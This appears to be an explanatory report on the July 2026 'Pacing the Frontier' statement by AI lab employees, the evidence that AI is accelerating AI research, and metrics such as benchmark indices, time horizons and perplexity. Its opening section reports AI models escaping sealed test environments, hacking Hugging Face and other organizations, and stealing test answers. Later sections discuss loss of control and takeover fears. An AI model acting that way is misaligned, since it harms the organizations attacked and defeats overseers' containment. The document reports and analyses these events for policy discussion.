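# The slowdown mechanisms requested in the July 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" statement

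## What the July 2026 statement asks Washington to do

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, is a short public statement in which employees of the leading AI companies ask the US government to help build tools that could slow the development of the most capable AI systems. The first 1,134 signers included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. The tools are meant to allow a slowdown across companies and borders if AI begins to improve faster than people can understand or control. The signers did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

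The signers call this "pacing", which has come to mean deliberately controlling how fast the most capable AI systems develop, with room to speed up as well as slow down. A pause, or temporary halt to improving the most capable models, is the extreme case.

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training. A company feeds it vast amounts of text and other data and later sets it practice tasks, and an automatic procedure adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model until its output improves. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers or do work. Training and inference both use compute, the computing power from specialized chips in data centers. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its maker has released it to the public.

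Automated AI research, the signers' main concern, uses both training and inference. A company runs copies of a finished model as researchers, and those copies design, build and test the next model. If each new model is a better researcher than the last, the work keeps speeding up. This feedback loop is usually called recursive self-improvement.

### How the statement came about

Anthropic had made a similar appeal almost eight weeks earlier. In its June 4 post "When AI Builds Itself", the company wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported. Anthropic's condition was that no competitor should use the halt to get ahead. According to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), many observers thought that condition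 nearly impossible to meet any time soon. On June 8, OpenAI suggested a multilateral body that could slow frontier development if necessary.

On July 16 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that the attack came from two of its own models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal one. The company had been testing their hacking skills in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Without being told to, the models escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* adds that they were loose for several days before OpenAI noticed. It also reports that Anthropic checked its own records and found that several of its Claude models had broken into three organizations from supposedly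 sealed test environments, beginning in April.

The signers do not mention Hugging Face in the statement, and Anthropic's June post shows that the idea was circulating before the break-in. Still, the incident gave the request a concrete example. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described widespread alarm inside and outside the companies and a wish for government to step in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

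### The argument and the request

The statement consists of two paragraphs and a one-sentence request. It opens with a cautious premise, that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research." The signers work at these companies and are reporting what the companies expect. They say nobody can predict exactly how much automation would speed things up, but they see a real risk of capabilities outpacing human understanding and control. The statement includes no data for either point.

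"Pacing the Frontier" gives as its reason for acting that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. The signers do not estimate how much time. The word "option" matters because it lets people who think a slowdown is premature sign alongside people who think it is overdue.

The statement then identifies two obstacles to slowing down. Companies and countries face intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which Axios and many others call a prisoner's dilemma, and the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress." Without those tools, a promise among the main rivals, which might otherwise be enough, is worth little to a company that cannot tell whether the others are keeping it. The Center for AI Safety emphasized this point in its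 summary of the letter for a general audience, saying that collective pacing would require a way for companies and countries to verify that everyone else was sticking to the agreement.

"Pacing the Frontier" asks the US government to "support an international effort" to create the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The request is modest in each of its parts. Washington would support the effort, but the statement leaves open who would lead it. The effort would be international from the start and would produce both technical and governmental tools, with any decision to use them coming later. A short preamble ties the request to "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases", a reference to the government's existing scrutiny of new models.

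That preamble fits poorly with the events of July. OpenAI told Nolan that one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was "an internal-only research prototype" that the company never meant to release, so monitoring releases would not have covered it. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI, who signed the statement, wrote more generally on its website that if oversight applies only to public models, the most advanced capabilities may move into private systems, and governments could end up slowing access to AI without slowing the frontier.

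"Pacing the Frontier" omits a good deal, some of it plainly on purpose. It does not call for a pause or for any change of speed in 2026. It gives no threshold that would trigger a slowdown, no method for measuring speed, and no deadline for building the tools. It also names no federal agency, treaty, institution, partner country or mechanism, such as a cap on compute, a licensing rule or an inspection scheme.

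Many readers confused asking for the ability to slow down with asking for a slowdown. ABC7 San Francisco (2026) carried a CNN wire story the next day under the headline "Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown". In August Senator Bernie Sanders cited the statement in a letter demanding that the companies pause at once, and said the signers wanted "a pause button". But Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan "they don't want a pause" after talking to many of the signers.

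### Who signed, and who stood behind it

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill on July 29 that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, Axios reported. Employees' open letters usually put pressure on management, but some managers signed this one and others helped draft it.

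The number of signers rose quickly. On launch day, a GitHub user's plain-text copy of the public list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), had 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the same total. The day after launch, the statement's website showed 1,171, and later that day Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* counted 1,224. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) gave 1,273 on July 30. By August 2 the total was 1,324, according to Willison (2026), and the signers included Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

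Anthropic supplied 533 of the launch-day signatures, or 47%. OpenAI had 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, which left 18 for all other employers. Andrew Trask set similar counts from the evening of July 28 against the number of employees that LinkedIn showed for each company, and Mowshowitz reproduced the result:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
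| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

These shares are rough. The Google row seems to divide the number of signers from all of Google by the staff of its AI division, Google DeepMind. At least one Google signer works in the cloud business, so DeepMind's own share is probably lower than 1.9%. The staff totals also include recruiters, salespeople and others who don't build models, although some of them signed too. Four percent is a small minority, and those who didn't sign could have disagreed, been indifferent or not yet been asked. Seniority is more telling because, as Mowshowitz points out, a far higher share of the best-known people signed. Besides Amodei and Pachocki, the signers included the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines, OpenAI's chief research officer, four more co-founders of Anthropic,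 and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

Mowshowitz singled out xAI, the AI company inside SpaceX, as the one major developer missing. A day later, Le360 listed xAI among the signers' employers, along with Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral, so xAI was not entirely absent. Le360's partial list includes no Chinese company, which matters at least as much as the gap at xAI because the request depends on an international effort.

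OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI said that AI development might someday accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, alongside other labs and the open-source community. Anthropic said that it supported the statement and that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. Neither company promised in its endorsement to slow down.

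The signers want quite different things, judging by the comments 70 of them left on launch day, which akrolsmir copied along with the names. David Clyde, who works on training at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but signed to have the option of slowing down. Micah Carroll of OpenAI could imagine an urgent need for an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Dylan Moore, who works on OpenAI's robotics team, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not to slow while competitors advance. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that an attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, made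 the same argument, calling deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be necessary but that nobody could safely invent in the middle of an emergency.

Even the word "slow" can mean very different things. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that most of the signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). On that view, the danger is a future acceleration, which pacing would cap. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models now, which goes well beyond the statement he signed in July.

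### Too mild, or too vague

Critics objected to the wording from two sides. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, called the statement progress but thought it badly understated the danger. He critiqued it clause by clause, and Mowshowitz reprinted the critique with replies.

Soares objected first to the opening, where the signers say that AI could help create a dramatically better future, though "that outcome is not guaranteed." He said experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilization or a chance above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks", because a lawmaker could take it to mean models that occasionally escape from a test, while a signer means machines that displace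 humanity. He thought security measures and oversight would be futile once self-improvement is properly under way. He wanted the signers to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control.

Mowshowitz agreed with much of this. He thought the opening sentence played down the danger more than any other, and he preferred Soares's clause about an option to stop to the original wording. But he argued that the word "stop" would have lost the statement many signatures, and that the ambiguity about the risks was deliberate and correct. In his view, security and oversight are necessary even if they are not sufficient, and a letter can get people to accept that they are necessary before arguing about whether they are sufficient. Soares read the preamble about monitoring releases as an attempt to look in control, while Mowshowitz read it as a pitch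 to the White House that presents the request as a continuation of existing policy.

The signers' comments give both Mowshowitz and Soares some support. Sawyer, Hadfield and Moore would probably not have signed a demand for the option to "stop", so Mowshowitz is probably right that stronger wording would have lost signers. But Soares is right that the text, with its phrase "not guaranteed", is milder than what some signers believe. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at something like 40%, while stressing that the number is very approximate. Thomas still endorsed the letter as written and thought it close to the best wording that so many people could have agreed on.

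Other critics have the opposite complaint, that the text is too general for lawmakers to do much with. Tim Fist, an AI policy researcher, pointed out that the signers neither specify what an intervention would look like nor give evidence that would convince a legislator. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued similarly at length in August. It divided the letter into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to pace is a good response. IFP found empirical support for the first, though with considerable uncertainty, and judged that the other two rest more on qualitative argument. The letter justifies none of them, and IFP considers "pacing" vague enough to cover many policies with very different costs.

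Mowshowitz agreed that both elements were missing but thought including them would have been a serious mistake, because naming a mechanism would have split the people who could agree that one was needed. That persuasively explains how the letter could collect 1,324 signatures, but it doesn't help an official who has to draft a budget line or a bill, so others had to define the mechanism.

IFP and *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) define pacing differently. IFP would have policymakers identify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Once a company crossed a threshold, incentives would push it to move compute and staff to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. AI capabilities might still improve much faster than they do now. *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when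 AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction, whether that is the United States alone or a group of countries. Because IFP's definition targets automated research rather than a capability level, it might not cover a company that reached a dangerous capability with human researchers alone, whereas the second definition would. A regulator would need different instruments to enforce each.

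By mid-November the disagreement was still unresolved. Leicht (2026) wrote of pacing, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, that "no one knows what that means." He thought the confusion was distorting the politics, since opponents could accuse supporters of wanting things they did not want, and supporters could promise benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver. He also expected governments to try to pace AI soon, whether or not the question was settled, and to choose a flawed design if no better ones were ready.

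## How AI systems doing AI research could speed up progress

The signers of the July statement want to be able to slow automated AI research. *When AI builds itself*, a June post by Anthropic, divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the computing infrastructure and oversee training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next.

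An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a long task on its own, can now do part of the work of AI research. It might write the code for a new training method, test it on a small model, read the results and propose the next test. Its developer then uses the changes that work in its next large training run. If the resulting model writes better code and needs fewer corrections, staff give it longer and vaguer tasks, and the following model may arrive sooner. Humans can keep choosing the goals throughout, so this feedback loop starts well before AI research is fully automated.

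### When the loop accelerates

Economists have a standard way of describing growth that comes from research, which also fits AI. In plain notation:

growth rate of A = c × R^L × A^(−B)

A is the quality of the AI, for instance how much useful work a model does with a given amount of compute. R is research effort, and the constant c only sets the scale. L measures how strongly the growth rate responds to effort. Doubling effort doubles the growth rate if L is 1 and raises it by about 41% if L is 0.5. B measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If B is 0.5, each doubling of quality cuts the growth rate by about 29% unless effort rises to make up for it.

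While humans do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire people and buy chips. Steady growth in effort then produces steady growth in quality, because the extra effort offsets the extra difficulty.

Once AI does the research, R rises with A. In the simplest case, R is proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes c × A^(L−B). If L is smaller than B, progress slows down even with AI doing all the work. If they are equal, progress stays steady. If L is larger than B, each improvement speeds up the next. With L at 1 and B at 0.5, each doubling of quality takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a year, the formula would imply infinitely many doublings within about three and a half years, so in practice growth would have to stop following the formula before then.

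Compute is the input most likely to run short. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the AI agents need chips to run. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats labor and compute for experiments as about equally important, so that R is the square root of labor times the square root of compute. Quadrupling labor on the same chips then only doubles the effort. With a fixed stock of chips, the formula therefore implies that growth accelerates only if L is more than twice B. In the example above, where L is 1 and B is 0.5, progress stays steady instead of accelerating.

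In a stronger version of the argument, extra researchers cannot make up for a lack of compute at all. If every useful experiment needs a fixed amount of compute, then once all the available chips are in use, adding AI researchers does not speed up progress, however many there are or however capable they are.

### How much of the work AI already does

Anthropic's June post has the most detailed public figures. As of May 2026, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before the company previewed its coding agent in February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff,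 the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

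Anthropic also had Claude agents work on an open research question, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two humans closed about 23% of it in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

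The evidence on judgment is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Its best model of November 2025 beat the human's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64%. Because Anthropic chose moments where the human had done badly and used another copy of Claude as the judge, the improvement between models is stronger evidence than the apparent win over people.

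OpenAI describes a similar change. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), by mid-August its median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for agents, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, valued the same usage at customer prices.

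Heavy use of AI agents doesn't prove that they speed up research. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments each in August, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that they also had much more compute, so the agents' contribution is hard to isolate. A human had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours. New OpenAI figures in November were also mixed. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks related to inference.

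### Whether progress has sped up

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives models and skilled humans the same tasks and measures each task's difficulty by how long the humans take. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. According to Anthropic's June post, Claude Opus 3 could handle software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. The post puts the doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven, so the growth rate has risen. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast and were getting harder to measure.

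The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Time horizons still don't show whether AI is causing the speedup, so METR sent a small team into Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October to study internal data and interview about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate is based on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities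 Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

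The main evidence against a speedup came from the research group Epoch AI, which runs the original index. IFP noted that, as of August, Epoch's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration, although Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend line.

People disagree partly because they count different models. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can see one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but that reading fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Epoch's August result and METR's finding can therefore both be right. The evidence as a whole makes a real speedup at Anthropic likely, but its size and how far it extends to the rest of the industry are much less certain.

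### What could still stop the acceleration

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress requires each researcher to do roughly ten times as much work. Progress comes from bigger training runs as well as better algorithms, so for overall progress to double, algorithmic progress must speed up by perhaps two to three times. If labor and compute matter equally to algorithmic progress, labor must grow by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to ten because ideas also get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report an increase of about twelve times. Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

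A surge of AI labor could double the growth rate once, with the effect then fading as research gets harder, even if L is smaller than B. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore separates two conclusions that many readers had conflated. He now expects full automation of AI research considerably sooner, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating with compute held fixed.

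Davidson looks at each link in the loop and concludes that better AI has produced much more research labor than he had expected. He argues that this labor has also produced more progress without a matching acceleration in compute, which rules out the strongest version of the bottleneck argument. Compute could still become the limit later, as labor keeps multiplying without a matching increase in chips. He thinks the last link, from research effort back to better AI, is only a little stronger than before. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. In its June post, Anthropic lists chip production, electricity and the speed of connections between chips as possible limits, though it thinks a stall is unlikely.

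IFP raises two further doubts. Models may run short of useful training data, and skill at tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to messy work where answers can't be checked. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer. In an undated analysis, Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures after companies began training models to reason at length, but those three mostly covered programming and mathematics.

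In its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than humans at grading philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar case from the companies' own records. It compares the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the lengths implied by benchmark trends. The implied lengths were 33 times OpenAI's actual figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the trend from June to October. This is a serious objection to forecasts that simply extend METR's trend line. It is a weaker objection to METR's finding at Anthropic, which is about how fast the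 models improve rather than how long they can work alone.

Even if skills in code and mathematics transfer poorly to other work, the loop might continue. Much of AI research can be checked, for example by measuring whether a training run got faster. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from incremental work of this kind, and that each human could steer far more of it by only setting directions. The models could then keep improving quickly at code and mathematics while lagging elsewhere. If progress depends instead on judging which ideas should get a large share of the company's chips, the humans making those choices would still limit its pace.

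### What faster progress would put at risk

IFP identifies three risks if automated research makes AI capabilities grow much faster. One is that attackers' abilities would improve faster than defenders can respond. Claude Mythos was a large jump in hacking ability, and IFP asks what would happen if jumps of that size came every week or every day. Defenders already struggle to keep up. In its first weeks of use in Anthropic's security project, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, and fixing them in time became the hard part. Biology could be worse, because models can already design working viral genomes, and a countermeasure to a new virus takes far longer to develop than a software patch.

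The signers worry most about losing control of AI systems. Companies already sometimes fail to contain their models, as OpenAI did in July, and IFP expects such failures to do more harm if models improve faster than the systems that monitor them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. IFP adds that a model with harmful tendencies would be especially dangerous if a company put it in charge of building its successors.

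The remaining risk is concentrated power. A company that automates its research could use models far more capable than any the public can buy for economic advantage, cyber operations or political persuasion. IFP calls this risk speculative and acknowledges that existing evidence is not enough to determine how likely any of the three risks is.

None of them requires L to exceed B. Davidson expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without a runaway loop, and thinks society could not handle that either. IFP also points out that automation can weaken human oversight regardless of its effect on the speed of progress. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck once Claude writes code faster than people can read it, and already has an automated Claude reviewer check every proposed change.

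## Measuring how fast AI capabilities are advancing

Pacing AI development requires a way to measure its speed. Companies and outside researchers mostly rely on three measures: an index that combines many tests, the time horizon, and a prediction score called perplexity. Researchers designed all three to track progress. Using them to enforce a limit is harder, because a company benefits from showing less progress if showing more brings restrictions.

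### Benchmark indices

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and it usually stops distinguishing better models from worse ones within a few years. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Near that limit, a much better model scores almost the same as its predecessor, and companies have stopped reporting their MMLU scores.

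The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the ceiling by joining many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. Epoch AI uses item response theory, a method that exam designers developed for comparing people who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Here s measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then finds the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known results. According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, models don't all have to take the same tests, so Epoch can add a hard new benchmark when an old one becomes too easy. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

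The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, but the margins of error are wide by comparison. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 162.5, with a 90% confidence interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The width of that interval equals about five and a half months of progress at the recent rate. Four leading models from April to July 2026 scored between 161 and 162.5, too close together for the index to rank them. This uncertainty matters less for a trend over several years, but an official trying to detect a change of speed within one season could easily miss it.

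The result also depends on which tests the index includes. Epoch AI built one index from a single programming benchmark, WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It was the only one of Epoch's four measures on which progress had not sped up. Epoch suggests this may be because companies had not aimed their recent training at such restrictive conditions. An index's units also depend on its formula, so a rise from 150 to 160 does not necessarily represent the same practical improvement as a rise from 130 to 140.

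Anthropic's in-house version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, according to the *Epoch AI* page of the same notes. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Private benchmarks are harder for other developers to train for, but they also prevent outsiders from repeating the calculation.

### Time horizons

METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to a model's results and finds the length at which its success rate falls to 50%. This length is the model's time horizon. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with METR researcher David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model might finish a task of that length much faster, and the figure does not mean that it can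 work unattended for almost five hours.

METR's choice of a 50% success rate greatly affects the time horizon it reports. If doubling a task's length halved the odds of success, a model with Opus 4.5's horizon would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 1 hour and 12 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of about three minutes. A 50% success rate may be enough for a hacker who can try again after each failure, but a company that lets agents run its research without supervision needs something closer to 99%. A rule that used time horizons would have to specify a success rate, and horizons at different success rates may not grow at the same pace.

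Time horizons partly measure a model's knowledge as well as its ability to keep going. Short tasks in such tests tend to need little specialist knowledge, while long ones often need a lot, so a model may fail a long task because it lacks that knowledge. METR also needs longer tasks as models improve, and it has to estimate how long a person would take on some of the longest, because no skilled person has completed them in a timed attempt. When a model succeeds at nearly everything in the set, its horizon depends on a handful of the hardest tasks.

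Benchmark indices and time horizons both rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning works best. If both start to rise faster at the same time, a shift in training could explain it, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general acceleration than it seems.

### Perplexity and the case for it

Perplexity needs no tasks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

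loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* uses this standard definition. Lower loss and lower perplexity are both better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

On November 22 Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's internal record of the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which was kept out of training. Competitors could use this record to judge how far the company had got. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses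 use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 between the first and last of these models, and the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. That looks like a small change for the gap in capability between the first ChatGPT and a model that solves open mathematical problems.

Pachocki argues that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from the simple process of training a predictor on a very large body of text. Prediction is equivalent to compression. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and a token with a probability of one eighth takes three. A better predictor can therefore store the same text in fewer bits, but only by finding more of the patterns in it. Pachocki thinks that tracking progress on such predictors is key to understanding advances in AI. He wants developers to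 compare their predictors' scores and use them in shared safety standards, including limits they would agree not to cross for now.

Perplexity also has practical advantages. Loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A model can't lower its loss by reasoning for longer before it answers, so the score doesn't depend on how much compute a tester spends on each question. Perplexity also reflects gains in efficiency, which a count of chips misses. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus considers it much better than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from getting more out of the same compute. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the comment in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

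*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself acknowledged. Scores are hard to compare across companies, they are far removed from evaluations that anyone can act on, they leave out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. Some text is impossible to predict, such as a programmer's arbitrary choice of variable name. Near the lowest achievable loss, a small reduction could take far more skill than the same reduction at a higher loss.

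The most awkward of these problems for anyone setting a limit is that loss is far removed from practical evaluations. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. But Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. Officials could record that a company had reached a loss of 0.72 without knowing whether its new model was any better at designing a virus.

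### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He said he was eager to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but he objected to basing a limit on it.

Kaplan noted that each company measures loss on its own data. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can therefore compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. Average loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two equally good models predict the same file, each with a total loss of 250. If one tokenizer cuts the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the first model's average loss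 is 1.00 and the second's is 1.25. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

The scores in the published curves aren't comparable, but engineers already know how to fix this, so it is no great obstacle to a future standard. Marin, an open project for building language models, divides the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared set of test texts for all the leading companies. It would have to keep the texts secret, since a company that knew them could train a model to do badly on them alone.

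The gains that companies make after pretraining are a much bigger problem. Perplexity measures the raw model, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write working code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) collects the examples from Kaplan's post, and Epoch's public index gives a check on Anthropic's private one:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
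|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about the same for all three Claude models | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 142 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

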